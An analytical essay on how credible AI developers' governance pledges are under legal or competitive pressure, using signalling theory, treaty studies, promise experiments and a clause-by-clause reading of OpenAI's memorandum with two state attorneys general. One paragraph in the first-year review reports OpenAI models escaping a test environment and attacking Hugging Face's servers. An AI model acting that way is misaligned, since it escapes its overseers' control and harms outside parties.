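# How much to trust governance pledges made under legal or competitive pressure

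## What a pledge under pressure is, and two reasons to believe one

A governance pledge is a promise by an organisation about how it will run itself: what it will test before it sells a product, whom it will let inspect its records, which practices it will stop. More exactly, a pledge is a public or formal statement by an organisation that it will or will not do something in future, whether or not a court could enforce it. Many pledges come under pressure, meaning that someone else has at that moment put a cost on staying silent. The cost can be legal (a lawsuit, an investigation, the review of a merger, a threatened law) or competitive, when rivals, customers or investors impose it. Some typical cases:

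- During a lawsuit: Nike, facing a claim that one of its shoe trademarks was invalid, promised in 2010 not to sue the small rival behind the claim over its existing designs.
- During an investigation: Google promised the US Federal Trade Commission in 2013 that websites could keep their content out of its specialised search services.
- During a deal review: SoftBank, buying the British chip designer ARM in 2016, undertook to at least double its UK workforce within five years.
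- Under threat of a law: American video game companies set up their own age ratings in 1994, while the Senate had a bill for a government ratings body before it.
- In a race with rivals: OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI first.

Pressure would lead almost anyone to make a promise. An AI developer facing a lawsuit has a reason to make a pledge whether or not it is sincere, so an outside observer can't easily tell whether it would carry out the pledge without being forced to. There are still two reasons to believe a pledge. It may be one that only a sincere developer would bother to make, or one that even an insincere developer will keep because breaking it would do the developer too much harm. Economists and scholars of international relations have worked on both ideas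 since the 1950s, mostly with job applicants and nuclear powers in mind.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In signalling theory, a sender knows something about itself that a receiver cannot see, and this hidden fact is called the sender's type. The receiver has to act on what the sender says or does. If the sender loses nothing by sending a message or by going back on it, the message is cheap talk.

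Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one to offer. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can hardly monitor performance, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way and her claim carries no information.

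In most cases, the two sides' interests overlap without coinciding, a situation Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyze in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose Sally's ability is a number, and she wants the employer to believe it is slightly higher than it is. The employer can't take a precise claim at face value, knowing she would shade it upward. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing what it does, she reveals only which of several ranges her ability falls in. The employer can believe this because to lie she would have to claim a different range, which would mislead him by more than she wants. The closer their interests, the more informative her claims can be. So a vague promise is not necessarily a sign of bad faith, since the listener might not have believed a more precise one.

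Unlike Sally's claim, a pledge is about what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for statements of intention. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to follow through. "I'm going to the Italian place", said to a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests. A promise to work hard in a joint venture fails both if each partner does better by slacking. A developer that promises restraint to stop a bill is much nearer to the slacking partner, because it wants legislators to believe the promise whether or not it intends to keep it, and it has no new reason to comply once the bill fails. Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less than this reasoning predicts, so a bare promise is probably worth a little more than nothing.

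Bare words fail in such cases because both types can say them equally easily. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a costly action can work better if it costs the wrong type more. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and the others 2. Schooling adds nothing to anyone's output, but y units of it cost less productive applicants y and more productive ones only y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, less productive applicants stay away when 2 − y* is below 1, and more productive ones enrol when 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2. Employers can then infer productivity from schooling, an outcome theorists call separating.

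The opposite outcome is pooling, in which both types send the same message, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Spence found that pooling can occur in the same market. If the schooling requirement is low enough, everyone meets it, and it remains stable even though the employer learns nothing from it. An industry in which every firm publishes a safety policy because customers expect one may be in much the same position.

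The same arithmetic applies to a pledge. Suppose a regulator is about to pass a rule that would cost a developer $10 million, but will drop it if convinced that the developer is sincere. The developer can simply promise to test its models thoroughly, or it can also let outside inspectors watch the tests starting tomorrow. A sincere developer was going to run the tests anyway, so the inspectors would cost it $3 million in staff time and lost secrecy. An insincere developer had planned to skip most of the tests, but with inspectors present it would have to run them, at a cost of $12 million.

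| Net gain if the regulator believes the pledge | Bare promise | Promise with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere developer | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Insincere developer | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Either developer gets a payoff of 0 from staying silent. Both would therefore make the bare promise, so the regulator learns nothing from it. Only the sincere developer invites the inspectors.

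But if the rule would cost 15 instead of 10, the insincere developer also gains by inviting the inspectors, coming out 3 ahead. The invitation distinguishes sincere developers from insincere ones only when being believed is worth more than 3 and less than 12. Pressure raises that value, so a step that would be good evidence of sincerity in a quiet year may be very weak evidence when a ruinous law is under consideration. Even then, the insincere developer runs the tests because the inspectors are there, so the regulator gets the testing despite learning nothing about the developer's character.

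### Binding oneself

The idea that a party can gain by giving up some of its own choices comes mostly from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled the idea he had started from as a graduate student, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A buyer has good reason to understate her top price, but if she makes herself unable to pay more, the seller has to believe her. A commitment device is an arrangement like this, in which a party removes some of its own future options or makes them less attractive. Odysseus used one when he had himself tied to the mast, and a company might use one by signing a contract with heavy penalties for breach.

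*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares paying and binding as ways for a government to convince a rival that its threat is serious. The government can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which it has to pay for whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that voters at home will punish it for backing down. Fearon calls this punishment audience costs.

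In his models, leaders in equilibrium never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that none sends the signal and then gives way when challenged. Intuitively, an adversary will discount any signal a bluffer would be willing to send, so resolute leaders send signals too strong for bluffers to copy. Leaders also do better on average by tying hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. A leader with tied hands loses nothing if the adversary yields, while troops cost money regardless. If the adversary does not yield, the leader can no longer back down without a substantial penalty.

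These results depend on several assumptions. The adversary has to see the signal, know roughly what the sender gives up or risks by sending it, and draw the right inference, and the audience has to be willing to punish. Fearon himself called it a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case. Each signal also has to be purely of one kind, but mobilising troops both costs money and improves the odds of winning. Slantchev (2005) therefore dropped that assumption in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that bluffing becomes possible again.

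A further assumption is that the sender's type does not change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) questions this assumption while examining whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Decision-makers leave or change their minds, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a party that AI has since made far richer or stronger. The paper is about governments, but a developer that promises now how it will behave with much more capable systems later faces the same two problems.

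Real pledges usually combine an entry cost with a penalty for breach. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models both: a state pays a fee to join an institution and a penalty if it then reneges. The penalty may be big enough to make a reliable state comply but too small to make an unreliable one comply. That case seems common, since by one count that Martin cites, allies break their alliance commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time. In an invented example, keeping the agreement is worth 8 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one, and breaking it is worth 10 to either, minus a penalty of 5. With an entry fee of 2, unreliable states have reason to join and cheat. With a fee of 6, only reliable states join, and with a fee of 9, nobody does. A heavier penalty lowers the fee needed to keep cheats out.

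In practice, though, states avoid tying their hands very tightly, Reiter (2025) argues from the record of the Cold War in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, because they fear that a binding promise will drag them into the wrong war. A developer that cannot foresee its rivals' next move has a similar reason to leave itself a way out.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied this thinking to AI, using Fearon's kinds of cost and two more from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

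| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only on breach | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At the start, for good | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Over time, after the promise | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At the start, though later actions can offset it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

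In Quek's experiments, each kind of costly signal improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. CSET is generous in classing public testing commitments as tied hands, because they are cheap talk unless somebody will penalize the developer for breaking them.

### Selection and constraint

One reason to believe a pledge is selection, meaning what an observer can infer from the pledge about its maker. The other is constraint, meaning how the pledge will affect its maker. Checking how often organisations keep their word does not show which is at work, and research on treaties shows why.

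States may have a good record of complying with treaties simply because the treaties require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replying to a group of scholars who by the mid-1990s had found that states mostly comply with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They give the example of a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, finds no more wrong notes in the district that cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they sign, so what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In their tariff model, where tariffs start at 100 percent, the threat of two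 periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain one that cuts them by more than about 37 percent.

The sharpest test concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, signatories had restrictions in about 26 percent of yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, controlled for the differences she could measure between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She argued that signing constrained governments because breaking the promise would put their reputation at risk.

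*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) found that countries began complying before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed, and the Fund generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most restrictions. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore mixed the treaty's effect with the effects of whatever led countries to sign. Using a statistical model meant to account for unmeasured causes such as political will, von Stein estimated the treaty's effect at 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost nothing after that.

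Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that this model could not give reliable estimates with any amount of data, because one of its variables predicted signing almost perfectly. They also reran it without the correction for selection, leaving everything else unchanged. The correction lowered the estimate only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, mainly how each handled time. When Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they got an effect close to the original one. Equally important, they argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, because the expected consequences of a breach help keep states that are unwilling to comply from signing.

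Simmons and Hopkins's reply looks stronger on the statistics, and von Stein's near-zero figure deserves little weight. Her warning about the raw comparison still holds, and Simmons and Hopkins accept it. The fifty-point gap between signatories and the rest does not measure the effect of signing. A company's record of kept promises does not measure the effect of pledging either, because a developer that has kept nineteen pledges out of twenty may have pledged only what it was already doing.

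The two reasons to believe a pledge can fail in different ways. Selection can stop being a good reason when a new chief executive takes over or the market worsens, even if nobody lied. Constraint lasts as long as someone is willing and able to penalize the developer for breaking the pledge. Pressure weakens selection, because insincere developers then make pledges too, but it can strengthen constraint, because whoever applies the pressure may be able to demand terms with penalties.

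An assessment therefore starts with the text, since a promise with a broad enough exception is easy to make and binds no one. The next step is timing, which bears on selection through the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the pledge is from a sincere developer than from an insincere one. What the developer stands to lose by breaking the pledge bears on constraint, and it depends on the size of the penalty and the odds that anyone will notice and act. The assessor then corrects both estimates using what other organisations did after similar promises. Checking comes last only because it has to wait for the developer to act, and the assessor should then ask what the developer would have done without the pledge.

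## Reading exactly what was promised

Pledges that sound alike can leave developers with very different amounts of freedom. If a developer promises to publish a safety report by 1 March each year, anyone can check on 2 March whether it has. But almost nothing it does later would clearly contradict a promise to "remain committed to transparency about safety". Headlines tend to blur this difference, so an assessor needs the pledge's exact wording and can ask seven questions about it.

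1. Whom does the pledge bind? A parent company, its subsidiary and a chief executive talking on a podcast are different promisers. If the one that signs is not the one that has to act, the pledge is worth only as much as the signer's control over the other.
2. What do they have to do? A result that outsiders can see, such as the doubling of ARM's UK workforce that SoftBank promised, is worth more than a promise to "aim" or "take steps". A promise to have a policy is not a promise to follow it. And a promise to do what the law already requires has little of the depth that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom looked for in treaties.
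3. Under which condition? "If the regulator approves our merger" narrows a pledge but leaves it firm, because the regulator decides whether the condition holds. If the promiser decides, the pledge applies only for as long as the promiser likes.
4. By when? Without a date, a company that has done nothing can always answer that it is still working on it.
5. What would count as a breach? A number leaves little to argue about. Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" need a judge, and the pledge loses most of its force if the promiser is the judge.
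6. Who can amend or waive it? A company can rewrite a policy on its own website overnight, but it can't rewrite a contract without the other side's agreement. The other side is then the waiver holder, meaning whoever can release the promiser from the pledge or choose not to enforce it. Anyone else who relies on the pledge is also relying on the waiver holder to insist on it.
7. When does it end? Some pledges run out on a fixed date. Others have no end date but lose their effect once the company is sold or reorganised.

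An exit clause is any wording that lets the promiser stop, amend or reinterpret the pledge without breaking it. It can be a condition, a vague standard, a power to amend or an early end date. Exit clauses have honest uses, since nobody can foresee everything. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, once had an exit clause in case a rival went ahead without comparable safeguards. The assessor should ask whether the clause applies in precisely the situations where the promiser would want to break the pledge. If it applies in three out of four of them, even a ruinous penalty protects the pledge only in the fourth.

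### Evidence from a game show

Most experiments on promising sort statements into promises and everything else. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) used the British television show *Golden Balls* to test whether finer differences in wording matter. In the final round, two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Before choosing, they talked freely, usually to convince each other that they would split.

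The fullest account of the method is in Turmunkh's dissertation, *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), which includes an earlier version of the study. The researchers transcribed the talks between 564 contestants in 282 episodes and coded whether each statement was explicit and whether it was conditional. "I will split" is explicit, whereas "I came here to split" only implies what the speaker will do now. "I will split if you split" is conditional on the other contestant's choice. The researchers expected people who planned to steal to avoid the plainest promises and prefer ones they could later reinterpret as true. For example, someone who steals after saying "I came here to split" can say that he changed his mind.

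| Statement | Example | Contestants who made it | Share of them who split | Estimated effect on the chance of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, unconditional | "I will split" | 211 | 66% | +22 points |
| Implicit, unconditional | "I came here to split" | 316 | 58% | +12 points |
| Explicit, conditional | "I will split if you split" | 39 | 59% | +5 points, not significant |
| Implicit, conditional | "I want us to split" | 180 | 48% | −3 points, not significant |

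Only 32 percent of those who made none of these statements split. Many contestants made several kinds, so the last column is the most informative. It shows how much each kind is estimated to add after accounting for the others and for factors such as age, gender and jackpot size. Repeating a statement added nothing, and "You can trust me" did not predict splitting. Statements about character, such as "It is not in my nature to steal", fit the theory badly. They count as implicit, but they were associated with a 24-point rise in splitting, about as much as an outright promise. Only 27 contestants made such a statement, though.

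These effects should apply to company pledges in the same direction, but not necessarily at the same size. A third of the contestants who said "I will split" stole anyway, and they were amateurs improvising in front of cameras. A company's lawyers choose its words slowly and may feel no discomfort about a convenient ambiguity. When a regulator negotiates the text, firm wording also partly reflects what the regulator insisted on, so it is weaker evidence of the company's sincerity. Firm wording still helps constrain the company, because breaches of vague wording are hard to identify and penalise.

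### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and turn the nonprofit into a separate charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, were already reviewing its plans. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after the two officials pressed it. Under the new plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, in exchange for a list of promises.

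Each side described the outcome in broad terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, California Attorney General's Office, 2025). OpenAI's chair, Taylor, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). The 28-clause memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI is more qualified on both points.

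The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Many clauses describe what the new company will do, but the company is not a party. If the company failed to publish a report, for example, California's claim under the memorandum would seem to be against the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors.

Clause 14 is the easiest to check because it sets a number and a deadline, and anyone can look up who sits on each board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the chair of its safety and security committee, has to serve only on the nonprofit's board. But "current" is ambiguous. It could mean in office in October 2025, which would require one of the directors serving then to leave the company's board, or in office at the deadline, in which case a newly appointed director could satisfy the clause.

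Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's special share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. This gives the attorney general time to act, but not a veto. Under clause 20, a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, and the nonprofit pays the reasonable costs of the review.

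Two further clauses make the memorandum much firmer than a policy on a website. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (clause 24), and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing (clause 27). But it sets no penalty for a breach and gives users, employees and rivals no way to enforce it. The attorney general can waive its terms, so its force depends on who holds that office and what other matters the office is handling.

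Clause 11 appears to be the strongest safety promise. Under it, the safety committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is a promise that the committee has the power, not that it will use it. The clause also requires the nonprofit to give notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that the authority can change. The board defined the committee's powers in a September 2024 resolution. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had not published the resolution.

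Keeping this power in clause 11 was a real concession, even though the committee had it before the memorandum. The right comparison is with what OpenAI would otherwise have done, and its December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with little more than a minority shareholder's influence.

Other clauses leave OpenAI much more room:

- In clause 12 OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It could hardly breach this without stopping all such work.
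- Clause 1 keeps both headquarters in California, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties, meaning directors' legal duties of loyalty and care. A board that wanted to leave would need to conclude that leaving served the mission. The 21 days' notice is probably worth more than the promise itself.
- Clause 4 obliges the company to publish OpenAI's 2018 charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious front-runner. The clause describes the charter as the principles that the company "will use", but it lays down no procedure for following them.
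- Under clause 15 most of the company's directors have to be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, which is checkable, but the company's board itself decides whether any other tie could compromise a director's judgement.

The most consequential exit is in clause 2. The nonprofit keeps control "so long as" it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Its own board decides whether to give them up. Nearly all of that board's members also sit on the company's board, so the people who oversee the business for its investors could also end the nonprofit's control of it. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control and trigger the 21 days' notice, though the memorandum does not define "change of control". Clause 7, which lists company decisions that need the nonprofit's approval, also lapses if the nonprofit no longer holds the shares.

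Clause 2 gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but omits "sole" from its power to remove them. The omission matters because, as Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter, other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

Delaware's conditions are largely the same, and some are clearer in the state attorney general's summary. The nonprofit's board will have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, including the committee chair, which avoids the ambiguity of "current". The nonprofit's mission "will remain in place after the recapitalization", whereas under California's clause 3 it will remain the mission "as of the Recapitalization", which could mean that day alone. Only California secured a promise about headquarters. The overlap helps anyone relying on these pledges,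 because OpenAI would need officials in both states to ignore a violation.

### The first year

The most detailed account of what OpenAI did next comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), which graded 20 of the California clauses in early September 2026. Its members regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, so they had no motive to grade leniently. They rated five clauses "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", usually because they had found no public sign of a breach. They called three "potentially noncompliant" and judged the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. They declared no outright breaches.

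| Clause | Record in the first year | Can an outsider judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: headquarters in California | OpenAI stayed in San Francisco | Yes, met |
| 2: control through Class N shares | The nonprofit still held the shares in September 2026 | Yes, met |
| 4: publish the charter | The charter stayed on OpenAI's website | Yes, met |
| 8: directors consider only the mission on safety | The company's charter contains the rule | The rule yes, the directors' reasons no |
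| 11: committee can halt releases | The chair testified to two formal requests for delay | In part |
| 12: measures to protect teens and others | OpenAI took some steps; critics and litigants call them inadequate | The wording sets no standard |
| 13: resources for the nonprofit | OpenAI has not published the agreement | No |
| 14: second nonprofit-only director | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Yes, met |
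| 15: independent majority | Sam Altman was the only manager on the board | Only whether directors are employees or managers |
| 16: independent committees for audit, pay and nominations | OpenAI had not confirmed that they existed | No |
| 17: public report at least annually | OpenAI had published none by early September 2026 | Yes |
| 18: regular meetings with the attorney general | Neither side has published anything about them | No |
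| 19: 21 days' notice | No known event had required notice by September 2026 | Not until such an event |

Clause 14 shows why primary documents matter. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, but both joined both boards, so it had still not complied by early September. On 9 September it appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which would have left the clause unmet. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment therefore met the requirement 49 days before the deadline, at least on the looser reading of "current".

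The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners in October 2026, accepts that the appointment satisfied the clause but calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It attributes the timing to an uproar over safety at OpenAI. The Foundation says the appointment builds on the commitments it made during the attorneys general's reviews. Both accounts may be right. The uproar could explain why OpenAI chose a safety researcher, while the clause better explains why he got no vote on the company's board, unlike the two directors before him. This is modest evidence that the clause constrained OpenAI.

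The evidence on clause 11 is harder to interpret. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. He added that its requests for more information had held up other models and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is real. But the committee is older than the memorandum, and Kolter's published remarks do not establish when the delays happened or which models they affected. The delays could have happened without the clause, much as countries in von Stein's study lifted their restrictions before signing the treaty.

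The uproar was about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain therefore rates clause 8 as potentially breached. The incident is a reason to worry about OpenAI's safety work, but clause 8 is about what directors may consider when they decide. Carelessness alone would not breach it, but deciding for the sake of profit would, even if the decision was sound. The critics do not know whether the safety committee played any part in the incident, and outsiders do not have the minutes or testimony that could settle the matter.

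The *Report Card* sometimes claims more than the memorandum supports. It says the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, but clause 13 obliges the company to give the nonprofit the services and resources it "reasonably" requires, and does not mention the committee. *Not For Private Gain* is more careful, saying that it found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The *Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. That may be a bad sign, but clause 3 refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and *Not For Private Gain* rates that clause as met.

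Bonta's office, the waiver holder, has some of the missing information, since it knows whether OpenAI has attended the meetings in clause 18 and what OpenAI disclosed there. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had withheld information about security incidents, but the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not the memorandum.

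OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and that sale may be the first serious test of the clauses on control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive it.

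## What the timing of a pledge says about its maker

The timing of a pledge can affect how much an observer should believe it. Suppose two developers publish identical pledges, one in a quiet month and the other two days before a legislature votes on a bill to regulate that developer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the timing should matter.

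### The update

The observer starts with a prior, meaning the probability they would have given to the developer's being sincere before they heard about the pledge. The chance that a developer is sincere and pledges is P(sincere) × P(pledge | sincere), where the last term is the probability that a sincere developer makes this pledge in these circumstances. The chance that it is insincere and pledges is P(insincere) × P(pledge | insincere). Once the developer has pledged, only these two possibilities remain, so dividing the first by the second gives the new odds that it is sincere:

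posterior odds = prior odds × P(pledge | sincere) / P(pledge | insincere)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 4, the pledge quadruples the odds that the developer is sincere. If it is 1, both types were equally likely to pledge, so the observer has learned nothing about the developer's sincerity.

Pressure makes a pledge weaker evidence of sincerity, mostly by raising the share of insincere developers who pledge. Without pressure, an insincere developer gains little from a pledge and risks embarrassment later, so it usually stays silent. A sincere developer has less to fear because it plans to do what it promises. When silence could hurt a developer legally or commercially, more developers of both types pledge. But many of the sincere ones would have pledged already, so their share has less room to rise, and the ratio of the sincere share to the insincere share falls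 towards 1.

The following numbers are assumed for illustration. Forty percent of developers are sincere, and the first two rows of the table give the shares of sincere and insincere developers that pledge.

| | In calm | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere developers that pledge | 60% | 98% |
| Insincere developers that pledge | 15% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pledge | 4 | 1.09 |
| Chance that a developer is sincere if it pledges | 73% | 42% |
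| Chance that it is sincere if it stays silent | 24% | 12% |

A pledge made in calm conditions raises the observer's estimate from 40 to 73 percent, but one made under pressure raises it only to 42 percent. An observer who sees a developer make a pledge only under pressure should therefore keep roughly the same opinion of the developer as before, not a lower one.

If a regulator is investigating a developer because the developer's own employees reported it, the investigation could be a good reason to start with less trust in the developer. The observer should make that adjustment once, before considering the pledge.

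Few outsiders could say whether 60 or 98 percent of sincere developers would make a given pledge, but they can limit how much a pledge made under heavy pressure should raise their trust without knowing this. The likelihood ratio is the share of sincere developers who would pledge divided by the share of insincere developers who would. The first share can't exceed 1, so if nine in ten insincere developers would pledge, the ratio is at most 1.11, and a 40 percent prior that the developer is sincere should rise to 43 percent at most.

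A pledge made under pressure can even make it less likely that the developer is sincere. A developer that takes promises seriously may refuse to sign a text it isn't sure it can honour, while a careless one signs anything. If 80 percent of sincere developers and 90 percent of insincere ones pledged under pressure, a pledge would lower the estimated probability of sincerity from 40 to 37 percent.

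### From sincerity to conduct

Most observers care less about whether a developer is sincere than about what it will do. To predict that, they need to know how often each type keeps its pledges:

P(kept) = P(sincere) × P(kept | sincere) + P(insincere) × P(kept | insincere)

Suppose first that nobody enforces the pledge, and that sincere developers keep it 80 percent of the time, since even they run into surprises, while insincere ones keep it 10 percent of the time. Developers then keep the calm pledge about 61 percent of the time and the pressured one about 39 percent. Using only the 40 percent prior that a developer is sincere, the forecast is 38 percent, so the pressured pledge raises it by one point.

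Suppose stronger enforcement raises the rates at which sincere and insincere developers keep their pledges to 95 and 70 percent. Developers then keep the pressured pledge about four times in five, even though the observer still gives only a 42 percent chance that its maker is sincere. A pledge can therefore be weak evidence of its maker's sincerity and still be a good predictor of what its maker will do. Developers keep the calm pledge 88 percent of the time, but its lead has shrunk from more than 20 points to fewer than 8. Enforcement narrows the gap between what sincere and insincere developers do, so the observer has less need to tell them apart. Estimating the two rates for a real pledge requires estimating the consequences of a breach for the developer.

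### When someone asks for the promise

Experiments with individuals offer a rough test of this reasoning, because in some of them people volunteer promises and in others someone asks for them. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) studied another television show, in which two finalists each chose to share a pot of money or grab it. Forty percent of players volunteered a promise to share, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to share than players who did not volunteer one. But promises that players made only because the presenter asked did not predict whether they shared.

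*A Public Dilemma* (2006), an earlier working paper by the same authors, gives more detail, though it counts somewhat fewer volunteers (45 of 138 players). The show was Dutch, and the median pot was €1,683, more than a typical month's income. The presenter asked 20 players who had not volunteered a promise whether they would share, and 19 said yes. With age, gender and pot size held constant, players who volunteered a promise were 48 percentage points more likely to share, while those who said yes to the presenter were 2 points less likely. The second estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so it does not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The presenter said he decided whether to ask mainly by how much time was left, which makes it less likely that he was singling out players who looked untrustworthy.

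In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2017), the person asking for a promise had money at stake. Player A could stay out, which gave both players €5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep €14 and leave A with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that paid A €12 five times out of six. In 84 pairs, A could write to B before B replied, and 61 of those A's asked B either to roll or to promise to roll. In about 30 other pairs, only B could write.

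| | B promised to roll | A trusted the promise | B kept the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asked | 95% (58 of 61) | 86% | 50% |
| A had no way to ask | 70% (21 of 30) | 67% | 57% |
| A could have asked but did not | 61% (14 of 23) | 50% | 43% |

Almost all B's promised when asked, and A's trusted the promises they had asked for more than volunteered ones. But B's kept both kinds about equally often, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Part of the extra trust is probably a selection effect, since trusting people may be more likely to ask. It was misplaced even so, because A's who had asked for and received a promise put their chance of getting the €12 at 63 percent on average, when it was about 42 percent. Trusting such a promise earned A €5 on average, the same as staying out. A regulator that has just extracted a pledge could easily make the same mistake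 of trusting it too much.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), in *Bare promises*, tested what happens when promising takes no effort. They used the same game, with dollars in place of euros, but instead of writing a free message, B chose between a blank sheet and one with a promise already printed on it. According to the longer working paper, *Broken Promises* (2008), 85 percent of B players sent the printed promise, whereas 57 percent had written their own in the earlier version. A players trusted 92 percent of the handwritten promises but only 56 percent of the printed ones, the same share that had trusted B when no messages were possible. B players kept 75 percent of the handwritten promises and 61 percent of the printed ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The instructions for the printed version also stated that the promise was not binding, which may have discouraged some players. A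 joint statement that someone else drafted and ten companies signed is closer to the printed sheet than to the handwritten message.

The largest experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) had 3,003 people in the United States play a five-player online game. Each player in turn could take some money and end the game, or pass, and everyone did well if all five passed. One group of players could not communicate. In the other three, players after the first made promises to the previous player, either to pass or to take. Promising was compulsory in one group, optional in another, and optional for a small fee in the third. The share who promised to pass fell from 81 percent when promising was compulsory to 60 percent when it was optional and 27 percent when it cost money. But players kept these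 promises 78, 81 and 82 percent of the time respectively, so the compulsory promises look almost as reliable as the paid ones.

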